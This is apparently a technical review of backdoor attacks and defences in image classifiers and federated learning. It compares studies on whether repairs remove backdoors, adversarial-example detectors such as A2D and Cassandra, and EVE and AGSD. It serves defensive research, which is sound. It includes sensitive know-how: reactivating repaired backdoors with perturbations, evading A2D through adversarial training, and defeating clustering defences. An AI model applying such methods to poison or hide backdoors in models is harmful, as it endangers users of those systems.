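In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) had already tested repaired models with better controls. They took models cleaned by five repair methods and trained each one for five more epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. If the backdoor were gone, a repaired model should relearn it no faster than a clean model would. Clean models kept a low ASR after this training, but the repaired models quickly regained the backdoor. Average ASR returned to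 about 82% for models repaired with Adversarial Neuron Pruning, one of the strongest methods in the 2022 comparison, and to about 85% for FST, another leading method.

This is good evidence that something of the backdoor survives, but the attacker has to change the model's weights. Min and colleagues therefore looked for a perturbation with the same effect. They trained a small network to produce, for each image, a perturbation within 16/255 that makes the repaired model give the answer that the retrained model gives for the unperturbed image. The attacker needs a retrained copy to train this network, but afterwards he only has to add the perturbations to images that already carry the trigger and send them to the repaired model. Min and colleagues report that this reactivates the backdoor.

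In Min and colleagues' first version, the perturbations also fooled clean models, and the researchers suspected that they were acting as ordinary adversarial examples. Min and colleagues then added a penalty to the training objective for perturbations that also changed the answers of a model without the backdoor. The guided search lacked this precaution, and the fact that Min and colleagues needed it is a reason to doubt success rates measured only on backdoored models.

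The two papers also differ on whether one repair removes the backdoor. Both groups fine-tuned backdoored models on images that carried the real trigger and their correct labels. Min and colleagues found that the repaired models kept a low ASR even after retraining, and used them as a stand-in for clean models. Abad and colleagues found that their guided search usually still worked after the repair, and inferred that the backdoor region was intact. If the repair does remove the backdoor, the guided search can succeed without one. Alternatively, the repair may have only stopped the model responding to that one trigger, which would make the trigger hard to relearn but leave other routes to the backdoor open. Running the guided search on a clean model would help to decide between these explanations.

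In a last experiment, Abad and colleagues fine-tuned models on the guided search's own perturbed images with correct labels, then ran the search again. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255, the search still succeeded for 95–99% of images with BadNets, Blend and WaNet, but for only 10% with Input-Aware. These results are compatible with those of Mu and colleagues, whose 2022 repair method also trains on adversarial examples with correct labels and left the original triggers almost powerless. Mu and colleagues measured whether the old trigger still worked, while Abad and colleagues measured whether another search could find new perturbations.

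Min and colleagues examined the straight line between the weights of a repaired model and those of the backdoored one. They attribute the weakness of most repairs to not moving the weights far enough from the backdoored model, which fine-tuning on the real trigger did. Their repair, Path-Aware Minimization, uses reconstructed triggers to push the model further along this line, and they report that it keeps the attack success rate low after retraining.

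### Inside a vision transformer

Karayalçin and colleagues studied a different kind of network, the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It cuts an image into square patches and passes a list of numbers for each patch through 12 layers. An extra list, the classification token, collects information from the patches, and the model computes its answer from the token's final values. The researchers used backdoored models from the public benchmark BackdoorBench that had been trained with 1%, 5% or 10% of the data poisoned.

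Three of the backdoors are new to this report. TrojanNN uses a fixed patch, as BadNets does, but the attacker computes the patch's pattern from a trained network. SSBA adds a different, nearly invisible pattern to each image. BPP reduces the number of colour levels in the image.

Their backdoor direction is also an average difference between triggered and clean versions of the same images, but they compute one for every layer. They then tested whether the direction controls the backdoor. Adding it to the activations of clean images sent 94% of them to the target class on average, across 33 models whose triggers worked at least 90% of the time. Deleting it from the weights, by replacing each relevant matrix *W* with $W - \hat r\hat r^{T}W$, cut the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7%. Average accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

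Deleting the direction can harm recognition of the target class more than these averages suggest. For CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoned data, Karayalçin and colleagues also report recall, apparently the share of genuine target-class images that the model still recognises. Recall fell from 75% to 14% for WaNet and from 90% to zero for TrojanNN. This barely affects overall accuracy, because the target class makes up only 1% of the images. In some models, then, the direction encodes much of the target class as well as the backdoor.

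To make the adversarial examples, they ran five steps of PGD from clean images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The target-class shares are calculated from their tables, which give counts out of 3,200 images. Each column corresponds to a different share of poisoned training data.

| Backdoor | CIFAR-10: 1% | 5% | 10% | CIFAR-100: 1% | 5% | 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 14% | 15% | 20% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 7.6% |
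| Blend | 21% | 18% | 19% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| TrojanNN | 18% | 20% | 18% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| SSBA | 17% | 17% | 16% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| WaNet | 11% | 35% | 38% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| BPP | 32% | 59% | 21% | 29% | 31% | 41% |
| Input-Aware | – | – | – | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10, class 0's share stays between 14% and 21% for BadNets, Blend, TrojanNN and SSBA. That is above the 10% an even spread would give, but it hardly varies with the type of backdoor or the amount of poison. It may therefore be the share class 0 normally receives on this network, though there is no count for a transformer without a backdoor to confirm this. Only WaNet and BPP are clearly above that range. On CIFAR-100, where an even spread gives 1%, BPP stands out again. BadNets reaches 7.6%, but Karayalçin and colleagues note that other classes received similar shares on those models.

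To see whether the perturbations acted through the backdoor, the researchers measured the cosine between the change each one caused in the classification token and the backdoor direction at the same layer. For WaNet on CIFAR-100 with 10% poison, the average cosine at layer 7 was 0.72 for perturbed examples classified as the target class and −0.18 for the rest. The corresponding averages were 0.84 and 0.21 for BPP, 0.08 and 0.08 for BadNets, and 0.15 and 0.14 for TrojanNN.

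At layer 11, the BadNets examples that reached the target class did separate from the others, with a cosine of 0.29 compared with −0.02. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this mostly to the label itself. The same objection applies to the guided search's measure of alignment. A gap in the middle layers is much better evidence, but it appears for only some backdoors.

They attribute the difference to the perturbation budget. WaNet and BPP change an image only slightly, so PGD can produce a similar effect within 8/255. BadNets and TrojanNN change a few pixels by more than the budget allows. SSBA fits this explanation on Tiny-ImageNet, where 69.5% of adversarial examples landed on the target class with 10% poison and the middle-layer cosines were about 0.8. It doesn't fit on the two CIFAR sets, where the trigger is just as faint but PGD didn't produce a similar effect. A faint trigger therefore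 seems to make the effect possible but not certain.

Even for WaNet, a large target-class share can include examples that didn't use the backdoor. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, 38% of the examples reached the target class, but their average cosine at layer 7 was only 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Such a wide spread suggests a mixture of examples that used the backdoor and examples that didn't. If the first group had a cosine of 0.72, as on CIFAR-100, and the second had −0.17, like the CIFAR-10 examples that reached other classes, then about 43% of them used the backdoor, or 16% of all images. The remaining 21% or so is close to the share that reached class 0 on the models with patch triggers. This rough estimate suggests that more than half of a raw target-class share can come from examples that didn't use the backdoor.

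PGD can also switch a backdoor off. When Karayalçin and colleagues ran 15 untargeted steps on triggered CIFAR-100 images, 22–29% of the images with Blend and WaNet triggers returned to their original class, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The changes pointed against the backdoor direction in the later layers for every type of trigger, including patches. PGD seems to need to undo the trigger's effect to push an image out of the target class, but it can push an image into that class in many other ways.

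They also tried to find backdoors from the weights alone. Their test multiplies the final layer's weights for each class by the weight matrices of the early layers and counts the unusually large entries. If one class has a far higher count than the others, it is the suspected target. The test readily exposed WaNet and BPP, gave borderline results for SSBA and failed on patch triggers like TrojanNN. Adversarial examples work and fail on roughly the same attacks, so a defender who combined the two tests would still have little ability to detect patch triggers.

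### Why the counts disagree

Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the 2022 effect is largely confined to data sets with few classes. WaNet's target class gets a share of 38% on CIFAR-10 and only 4% on CIFAR-100, but both are about four times what an even spread across classes would give (10% and 1%). Their results also include shares of 41% for BPP with 100 classes and 69.5% for SSBA with 200. More importantly, the number of classes cannot explain why studies disagree on CIFAR-10 itself. The next table compares these studies for WaNet with class 0 as the target. For the earlier work, the share comes from Niu and colleagues and the other details from Mu and colleagues.

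| | Earlier work | Abad and colleagues | Karayalçin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target-class share | 38% | 1% | 38% |
| Network | ResNet-18 (pre-activation version) | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 94% | 79% | 95% (average of 12 CIFAR-10 models) |
| Poisoned training data | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Perturbation | tuned to each attack, no values given | 8/255, 20 steps | 8/255, 5 steps |

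The transformer's result matches the older ResNet's almost exactly, while the newer ResNet's result differs. A simple contrast between convolutional networks and transformers therefore doesn't explain the difference. The budget doesn't explain it either, since the two 2026 experiments used the same budget and got 1% and 38%.

Pretraining on ImageNet is an unlikely explanation. Abad and colleagues started from pretrained weights, while Mu and colleagues mention pretrained weights only for Tiny-ImageNet. But the BackdoorBench models, which show the effect, were probably pretrained too, since a transformer of this size seldom reaches 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 otherwise. The number of steps might matter, although the gradient formula suggests that extra steps mostly reinforce whichever wrong class scored highest early on.

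The strength of the backdoor is a more likely explanation. The WaNet trigger worked on 99.5% of images for Mu and colleagues and on 60% for Abad and colleagues. In the transformers, WaNet's share rose from 11% with 1% poison to 38% with 10%, and Karayalçin and colleagues say that some of their models with 1% poison reached an ASR of only about 40–70%. A partly learned backdoor may not be sensitive enough for adversarial perturbations to push images into the target class rather than the nearest ordinary class. This could explain the WaNet results but not all of the newer ResNet results, because BadNets had an ASR of 97% there and the target class was still among the rarest labels.

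Low accuracy on clean images could be part of the answer. A model that gets one image in five wrong often gives substantial probability to a wrong class other than the backdoor's target, and the attack increases that probability. In a more accurate model, these classes start with lower probabilities, so the backdoor has less to overcome. Accuracy can't be decisive on its own, though, because the BPP model for CIFAR-100 with 5% poison classified only 72% of clean images correctly, and 31% of its adversarial examples still went to the target class.

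Chance differences between training runs may matter as much as any of these factors. Each share in the transformer table comes from a single model, and the amount of poison can't explain some of the changes. BPP's share on CIFAR-10 falls from 59% with 5% poison to 21% with 10%, while SSBA's share on Tiny-ImageNet rises from 4% to 69.5%. The ten WaNet models in the earlier work varied much less, so the effect was stable across models trained with one laboratory's recipe. Nobody has yet trained many models with the same backdoor and target class, varied one of these factors at a time, and counted the labels on clean models for comparison.

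## Testing a finished model by its sensitivity to adversarial examples

The experiments so far give conflicting results about which wrong label a backdoored model assigns to an adversarial example. A simpler test measures only how much accuracy the model loses on such examples. In *Attack To Defend*, Fares and Nandakumar (2024) used this idea to build A2D, a detector for people who get a finished model from someone else and can only send it queries. They argue that a backdoor makes a model easier to fool, even with adversarial examples computed on a different model. A2D flagged 80–100% of the poisoned models in their main tests and at most 6.8% of the benign ones. The main doubt is whether it can distinguish a backdoor from the many harmless reasons why one model is easier to fool than another.

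### Two forerunners from 2020

Borji (2020), in *Adversarial examples are useful too!*, looked for the trigger itself in averages of adversarial examples. In one experiment on MNIST, he added a small C-shaped patch to 2,000 images of the digit 8, relabelled them as 9 and fine-tuned a clean network on the result. He then applied FGSM repeatedly to blank images, random noise or real digits, grouped the results by the network's predicted label and averaged each group. The patch appeared in the top right corner of the average 9, but not in the average 9 from a clean network. Borji's repeated steps could change a pixel by much more than a budget like 8/255 allows, which is probably why the patch was visible at all.

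The method needs a clean network for comparison and, in its basic form, a person to look at the pictures. Borji also measured the distance between the two networks' averages, which was largest for either the source or the target digit. His results for faint, blended triggers were unclear, but those backdoors hardly worked. He did not test photographs.

Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020), in *Cassandra*, replaced the human eye with a trained classifier. Their detector computes universal perturbations, single patterns that each fool the model on most images (they aimed for 80%). They expected backdoored models to need weaker patterns, because poisoning moves the boundaries between classes closer to ordinary images. They measured this by the attack difficulty

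$$\gamma = \frac{E}{S},$$

where *E* is the sum of the absolute pixel changes in the pattern and *S* is the share of images it fools. If a benign model needs a pattern with *E* = 120 to reach 80%, its difficulty is 150. A backdoored model that needs only *E* = 60 has a difficulty of 75.

The classifier receives γ and features of both the whole pattern and its most intense 50 × 50 region, where the shape of a trigger might appear. It correctly classified 94.4% of small MNIST networks and about 92% of traffic-sign models in two collections from the public TrojAI contest, one of 200 models and one of 1,000. Without γ, accuracy on the smaller collection fell from 92.5% to 85%, so most of the evidence came from the pattern's appearance.

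Cassandra needs hundreds of models labelled benign or poisoned for training, and it can miss backdoors unlike those in its training set. When Fares and Nandakumar trained it on 240 benign and 240 poisoned models, its accuracy on GTSRB was 99% for fixed patches but 50%, the same as guessing, for four of the seven attacks.

### How A2D works

A2D keeps Cassandra's central hypothesis and drops the trained classifier. The defender needs a small set of clean, correctly labelled images. In the main experiments this was 2% of the training set, or 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. The procedure has four steps:

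1. Train a reference model on the clean images. Its architecture can differ from the suspect model's.
2. Run PGD against the reference model with different budgets, and find the smallest one that destroys at least 99% of its accuracy.
3. Give the suspect model both the clean images and the adversarial examples from step 2, and record its accuracy on each.
4. Calculate the suspect model's sensitivity, and flag the model if this reaches a threshold.

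Sensitivity is the share of its clean accuracy that a model loses under attack:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{adv}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Suppose a benign model classifies 90% of the clean images correctly and 45% of the adversarial ones. Its sensitivity is (90 − 45)/90 = 0.50. A poisoned model whose accuracy drops from 88% to 22% has a sensitivity of 0.75, so a threshold of 0.65 flags the poisoned model but not the benign one. Dividing by the clean accuracy makes models of different quality comparable. A weak model whose accuracy drops from 60% to 15% loses the same 45 percentage points as the benign model, but its sensitivity is 0.75.

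A defender who computes the adversarial examples on a reference model doesn't need the suspect model's weights. These examples are also less effective than ones computed on the suspect model itself, so backdoored and clean models can differ in sensitivity. PGD computed directly on an ordinary model usually destroys almost all of its accuracy, whether or not it has a backdoor, so both kinds of model would have a sensitivity near 1.

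*Supplementary Material for Attack To Defend* (2024) describes a version for defenders who have the weights. This version averages sensitivity over many budgets, and the suggested threshold is the highest value among several clean reference models. Having the weights did not always improve detection. For patch triggers on CIFAR-10, detection accuracy was 86.4% with the weights and 93% with queries alone.

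### Detection rates and the threshold

Fares and Nandakumar trained 50 benign models for each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They also trained poisoned models using seven attacks, with 50 models each for BadNets-style patches and Blend, and 20 for each of the others. Label-consistent poisoning is the only attack not already described in this report. The attacker makes images of the target class harder to recognise before adding the trigger, so that the network relies on the trigger even though every label is correct. The table gives true and false detection rates, averaged over five runs.

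| Backdoor | MNIST: true / false | CIFAR-10: true / false | GTSRB: true / false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets-style patch | 89.6% / 0.4% | 92.8% / 6.8% | 98.8% / 5.2% |
| Blend | 99.6% / 0.4% | 80% / 6.8% | 100% / 5.2% |
| WaNet | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Input-Aware | 100% / 0% | 90% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Label-consistent | – | 90% / 0% | 90% / 0% |
| SIG | – | 100% / 0% | 91% / 0% |
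| SSBA | – | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

A2D beat Cassandra and four other detectors in almost every comparison. The exceptions were Blend on CIFAR-10, where A2D's accuracy was 86.6% and the best rival's was 90%, and patches on GTSRB, where A2D's was 96.8% and Cassandra's was 99%. On a two-class chest X-ray task, A2D's accuracy was 80% for Blend, 87.5% for WaNet and 100% for Input-Aware.

Even with a false detection rate of 6.8%, most alarms can be false if backdoors are rare. If ten of 1,000 models had a patch backdoor, the CIFAR-10 rates would give about nine correct alarms and 67 false ones. Fares and Nandakumar consider false alarms less harmful than missed backdoors, which leave the user with a false sense of security.

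The false detection rates of zero in the table are uncertain. The false detection rate depends on the benign models, the probes and the threshold, not on the attack. It differs between the CIFAR-10 rows, so at least one of the three must have changed. The reported accuracies are consistent with equal numbers of benign and poisoned models in each comparison, so the rows with 20 poisoned models may also use only 20 benign ones. Even if none of 20 benign models is flagged, the true rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

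Fares and Nandakumar also report an area under the ROC curve of 86.2% for Input-Aware on CIFAR-10, which conflicts with the table. This area is the probability that a random poisoned model scores higher than a random benign one, so a detector that catches 90% of poisoned models without a false alarm, as in the table, must have an area of at least 90%. The two results must come from different models or different runs.

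The accuracy figures use the threshold that minimised false detections, and values between 0.6 and 0.7 proved effective. This rule can't be complete, because a threshold above every score would produce no false detections but would also detect nothing. It also requires knowing which models are benign. A defender with one suspect model has to trust the published range or train benign models for comparison, whereas a federated learning server can compare its clients' models with each other.

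The poisoned models may have been easy to detect. Fares and Nandakumar say they poisoned between 5% and 50% of the training data, and *Pick your Poison* (2023) finds that heavier poisoning makes a backdoor more robust but also easier to detect. Independent tests would help, but no comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to include A2D. A2D's developers also produced the figures for rival methods. This is a concern because *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found inconsistent set-ups and metrics across the field.

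### Unusually large perturbations

The budgets that A2D selects are far larger than those in most work on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 it selected 0.9, where 1 is the full range of a pixel value. This is about 230/255, compared with the usual 8/255, and would let a pixel at 100 move to any value from 0 to 255. On GTSRB the budget varied between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on the number of images and the size of the clean set.

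The reference model's resistance to smaller perturbations is strange, because ordinary CIFAR-10 networks normally lose nearly all their accuracy at 8/255. One possible reason is that A2D attacks the reference model on its training images, which it classifies perfectly. Its loss on them may be so close to zero that the gradient gives PGD little guidance.

PGD's perturbations may also have been much smaller than the budget allowed. Benign models with a sensitivity below 0.7 kept more than 30% of their accuracy, which would be surprising if the perturbations had used most of the pixel range. If they did use most of it, the test would measure resistance to heavy, structured noise rather than to the near-invisible changes usually called adversarial examples.

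Detection was less accurate with smaller perturbation budgets. When Fares and Nandakumar required the reference model to lose only 80% of its accuracy, the budget on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.2 and the average detection accuracy fell from 94.5% to 89.6%. On GTSRB, the same change reduced the budget from 0.4 to 0.006, about 1.5/255, and the average detection accuracy from 96.5% to 85.1%. The type of attack also matters. With single-step FGSM on CIFAR-10, A2D wrongly flagged 24% of benign models.

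### Why a backdoor might raise sensitivity

Fares and Nandakumar suggest that poisoning creates an easy path through the network, which adversarial perturbations can use. To test this, they gave a model a clean image, the same image with a patch trigger, and an adversarial version computed on that model. They listed the 10,000 neurons whose activations the trigger changed most and the 10,000 that the adversarial perturbation changed most, then divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. If 4,000 neurons are on both lists, 16,000 are on at least one, and the overlap is 25%.

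The overlap tended to be higher in poisoned models than in benign ones, by an amount that varied with the architecture and the attack. This fits their explanation but is open to the same objection as the 2022 feature distances. The trigger usually changes the predicted label only in a poisoned model, and that change alone could make the two lists more alike.

The experiment also doesn't test whether perturbations transfer between models, which A2D depends on. The reference model has no backdoor, so its gradient can't point towards one. The explanation therefore works only if a backdoor makes a model vulnerable to a broad range of perturbations, including those computed without any knowledge of the backdoor. Zhang, Mian and colleagues proposed that poisoning brings class boundaries closer, which would have this effect, but neither paper proves that this generally happens.

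The supplement first reports that sensitivity fell as a Blend trigger became more visible, but then reports no consistent trend. A2D detected all of these backdoored models. Trigger size, from 2 × 2 to 10 × 10 pixels, did not affect detection.

### Benign reasons for high or low sensitivity

An honest developer can deliberately change a model's sensitivity. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a model's error on adversarial examples into its ordinary error and a "boundary error", the extra error that the perturbations cause. The numerator of A2D's sensitivity estimates this extra error. The paper's training method, TRADES, lets the developer reduce boundary error by accepting lower accuracy. Two benign models for the same task can therefore have very different sensitivities.

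Architecture is another possible cause. Fares and Nandakumar tested all nine pairings of three convolutional networks as reference and suspect model. Detection accuracy ranged from 92.8% to 97.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.9% to 100% on GTSRB, so the choice of reference model hardly mattered. These results don't establish whether a benign model of one architecture could resemble a poisoned model of another. In at least one experiment, they compared poisoned models with benign models of the same architecture.

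A smaller test is more encouraging. With a ResNet-18 as the reference, all ten poisoned vision transformers trained on ImageNet had a sensitivity above 0.7, and ten benign ones scored much lower. The same 0.7 threshold separated four benign CIFAR-10 models from four poisoned by Sleeper Agent, an attack that hides its trigger during training.

Differences in training are a more serious problem because they could affect the main results. The label-consistent, SIG and SSBA models were trained with BackdoorBench's code, while Fares and Nandakumar list their own settings for the other attacks. If they also trained the benign models with their own code, A2D may have partly detected differences in training rather than backdoors. Comparing poisoned and benign models trained with the same code would rule this out.

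A2D's accuracy stayed the same for most attacks when the defender's clean images came from outside the suspect model's training set, but it fell from 93% to 85% for patches on CIFAR-10 and from 95% to 80% for label-consistent poisoning on GTSRB. Every benign model was trained on the full training set, so these results don't show how A2D would treat honest models trained on little data or an unusual mix of classes, as in federated learning.

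An experiment in the supplement comes closest to testing adversarial training as a benign cause. Fares and Nandakumar trained models adversarially for 100 epochs with a budget of 8/255 and then poisoned them. A2D still caught 90–100% of them, but its false detection rate rose to 16% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on GTSRB. The supplement doesn't state whether the benign models were also adversarially trained. If they were, their sensitivity should have fallen, so fewer should have crossed a fixed threshold. If they were the ordinary models from the main test, the same threshold should have flagged about as many as before. In either case, the increase suggests that the threshold had to be lowered to catch the poisoned models.

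### Robust models with backdoors

A backdoored model with low sensitivity to adversarial perturbations could evade A2D. Fares and Nandakumar tried to build one by training a network on clean images, triggered images and adversarial examples together, but the attack success rate (ASR) dropped substantially. They concluded that the goals conflict, since poisoning trains the model to assign triggered images to the target class, while adversarial training teaches it to classify perturbed images as their original class.

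Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) had earlier found the opposite in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*. They put a small sticker on target-class images making up 5% of the training set and left the labels correct. They then trained one network normally and another adversarially on the same poisoned data. The sensitivities in the table are calculated from the networks' accuracies.

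| Data set | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Sensitivity | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 1.00 | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 0.05 | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90% | 0% | 1.00 | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 0.38 | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 1.00 | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 0.67 | 65.4% |

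On all three data sets, the network that better resisted adversarial examples had the stronger backdoor. It also learned the backdoor from much weaker poisoning. With only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, the ASR was 88.9% after adversarial training and 15.2% after ordinary training. A single-pixel trigger reached 69.8% after adversarial training, compared with 31.1% after ordinary training.

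Weng and colleagues explain this by the features that the networks use. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns that a small perturbation can erase and more on conspicuous ones, such as a sticker that always accompanies the same class. The review summary that the NeurIPS conference (2020) published with the paper favours this narrower claim over a general trade-off. The paper's results support that caution. A CIFAR-10 network with added denoising layers had an ASR of 99.6% but no resistance to PGD, so a strong backdoor doesn't require a robust model.

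The trade-off affects other defences in different ways. Two methods that search the training data for poisoned images found 81.6% and 100% of them on CIFAR-10 when the attacker used false labels and the model was trained in the ordinary way. They found only about half when the labels were correct and the model was adversarially trained. But a repair method that reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it worked better on robust models. For a complex watermark trigger on CIFAR-10, the ASR after repair was 1.2% for the robust model and 39.3% for the ordinary one.

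Differences in triggers and labels probably explain much of the conflict with Fares and Nandakumar. Their argument applies best to a faint trigger with false labels, because adversarial training can produce similar patterns and teach the network to ignore them. It applies less to a sticker that changes pixels by far more than the training budget allows. In the experiments by Weng and colleagues, the triggered images also kept their correct labels, so both parts of the training pushed them towards the same class. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) supports this explanation, finding that adversarial training with the usual perturbations works only against certain trigger patterns.

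The sensitivity of 0.38 on CIFAR-10 is well below A2D's threshold, but the figures are not directly comparable. Weng and colleagues attacked each network directly with small perturbations, whereas A2D transfers much larger ones from another model. Adversarial training at 8/255 may give little protection against these larger perturbations. Still, their results show that backdoored models need not be sensitive to adversarial examples in general. An attacker who can choose the trigger and the training method could plausibly evade A2D, though the model would lose about 11 percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

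## Evil vs Evil: comparing clients' updates on adversarial examples

In each round, a federated learning server receives several models that started from the same weights, so it can compare them instead of relying on a fixed threshold. *Evil vs evil* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this comparison in a defence called EVE. The server feeds adversarial examples to each client's updated model, groups the models by their responses and averages only those it classifies as benign. Liu, Li and colleagues report that EVE reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99% to 1% when 40% of clients were malicious.

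This is a strong result for the global model, but it doesn't show how many updates EVE classified correctly. The closest later test of the idea is in *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (Ali, Nepal and colleagues, 2024), which evaluates a related defence, AGSD. AGSD worked well when clients had similar data but failed when their data differed a lot.

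### How EVE works

Liu and colleagues first experimented with backdoors in federated learning and found that adversarial perturbations can activate a backdoor. Mu and colleagues had reported a similar effect in single models in 2022. EVE doesn't cite that paper, so the two groups probably made the observation independently.

The server first collects a small set of clean examples for the model's main task and turns them into adversarial examples. It then observes how each updated model behaves on them and uses a clustering algorithm to separate benign models from the rest. The abstract does not specify three details that largely determine when such a defence can work.

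The server can compute the adversarial examples on each client's update or on the current global model. If it attacks each update separately, the gradient can lead to that client's own backdoor. But a direct attack ruins a benign model's accuracy too, so the useful evidence would be which wrong labels the model predicts. If the server attacks the global model, it needs only one set of examples for all clients, but the gradient can't point towards a backdoor until one has entered that model. A2D's reference model has the same limitation.

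It is also unclear which response the server records. Label counts could miss an all-to-all backdoor, while accuracy would measure something closer to A2D's sensitivity and carry the same risk of false alarms.

Finally, clustering sorts models into groups but doesn't identify the benign group. The server could keep the largest group, which assumes that most clients in the round are honest. Testing with 40% malicious clients is consistent with that rule but doesn't prove that EVE uses it. The server could instead keep the group whose wrong labels are more evenly spread. This wouldn't require an honest majority, but the 2022 effect would have to hold for the backdoor in question.

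The bibliography cites a form of k-means, which divides the models into a number of groups fixed in advance, and affinity propagation, which finds the number of groups itself. The choice would matter in rounds without an attack, because k-means with two groups always splits the clients, and a server that kept only one group would reject honest clients.

### An invented round with ten clients

Suppose a server receives ten updates, four of them malicious. It runs untargeted PGD on each model, starting from the same 100 clean images in ten classes, and records the largest share that any one wrong label receives. It then splits the clients into two groups with k-means and keeps the larger group.

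The models of five honest clients give their most common label to 14%, 15%, 17%, 18% and 19% of the adversarial examples. The sixth honest client has mostly pictures of dogs, and its model labels 31% of the examples "dog". The shares for three malicious clients are 38%, 41% and 45%, but the fourth client's model has learned its backdoor only weakly and has a share of 21%.

K-means looks for the split that minimises the total squared distance between each client's value and its group's average. Here it splits the clients between 21% and 31%, which gives group averages of about 17% and 39% and a total squared distance of 138. Moving the dog photographer into the lower group would raise that total to 218.

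The server therefore keeps five honest clients and one malicious one. Its true detection rate is 75%, and its false detection rate is one in six, or 17%. If all clients have the same amount of data, the missed client's weight in the average rises from one tenth to one sixth, so it needs to multiply its change by six instead of ten to replace the global model.

Random selection can produce a much worse round. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random, the malicious clients outnumber the honest ones in about 15% of rounds and tie with them in another 21%. When six of the ten are malicious and the clustering works perfectly, a server that keeps the larger group averages only poisoned updates.

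### How well could 100 probes separate the models?

The single-model experiments allow a rough estimate. Suppose all 100 probes start from images outside the target class, and every perturbation changes the model's answer. A benign ten-class model that spreads its wrong labels evenly gives the target label to one probe in nine, or about 11%. If the true share is *p* and the server uses *n* probes, the measured share has a standard deviation of

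$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is 3.1 percentage points here. A backdoored model with a target-class share of 40%, roughly what the 2022 experiments found for WaNet, lies 29 points higher, or about nine standard deviations. The server could flag any model that gives one label to at least 25 of the 100 probes. It would then wrongly flag about one benign model in a thousand or fewer, and miss a similar proportion of backdoored ones.

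The estimate is much less encouraging with 100 classes. If the probes are spread evenly across the wrong labels, each label gets about 1% of them, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. A target-class share of 4%, as in one WaNet transformer trained on CIFAR-100, is about three standard deviations above that.

The server doesn't know which label is the target, so it has to check about 100 of them. A benign model gives any particular wrong label to at least four of the 100 probes about 1.9% of the time, so roughly 85% of benign models would have at least one label that reaches four probes. A backdoored model that gives its target label to 4% of probes on average would reach four only 57% of the time. Using 1,000 probes and flagging any label given to at least 25 of them would reduce both error rates to below 1%.

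These calculations assume that shares measured on single, finished models also apply to clients' updates. But a client trains only briefly in each round, so its backdoor may be incomplete. Even some finished models had a target-class share no higher than an even spread would give, and more probes would not help with those.

Non-IID data cause another problem, because honest clients' true shares then differ from one another. Suppose those shares have a standard deviation of 10 points in the ten-class case. Adding the chance variation from 100 probes raises this to 10.5 points, so the gap falls from nine standard deviations to 2.8. Even with unlimited probes, it would only reach 2.9.

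### What the fall from 99% to 1% shows

Liu and colleagues tested EVE on four data sets against five other defences, none of which are named in the abstract. The data sets are probably MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and Labeled Faces in the Wild, since the bibliography cites the original paper for each. The five defences can't be identified the same way, because the bibliography lists more than five candidates.

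The 99% ASR means that averaging alone did not stop the attack, so EVE must have prevented most of the damage in that test. But Liu and colleagues write that EVE "can" achieve this reduction, which suggests a favourable case rather than an average over the four data sets.

An ASR of 1% also doesn't measure how many honest updates EVE rejected. In the invented round, the ASR could be equally low if the server kept only one of the six honest clients and rejected everyone else. Liu and colleagues report no loss of performance on the main task, which makes such extreme rejection less likely. But if clients have similar data, the server can reject many of them without much effect on accuracy.

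A low ASR can even come from a model that no longer works. In one test on the GTSRB traffic-sign data set, Ali and colleagues used Neurotoxin, an attack that hides a backdoor in weights that training by honest clients seldom changes. With Multi-Krum, a defence that averages the updates closest to their neighbours, the ASR was only 1%, but the model also classified only 1% of clean images correctly.

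Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of EVE or reported using it outside research. *Survey of Backdoor Attack and Defense Algorithms Based on Federated Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) omits it from a comparison of ten defences, and Ali and colleagues don't include it among the six rivals they test. The *Evil vs evil* abstract describes the code as open source, so other researchers could measure the missing detection rates.

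### AGSD, a later test of the same idea

AGSD (Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense) rests on two observations about backdoored models. Ali and colleagues applied the single-step FGSM attack to 500 traffic-sign images and compared clean and backdoored ResNet-18 models. The backdoored models predicted a narrower range of labels and were more confident in their wrong answers. Both differences grew with the strength of the backdoor.

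In each round, AGSD scales all the clients' changes to the same length and averages them into a preliminary model. Because this model may contain the backdoor, it is useful for finding perturbations that activate the backdoor. The server then sorts the clients into two groups by how their weights differ from the previous global model and from the preliminary one.

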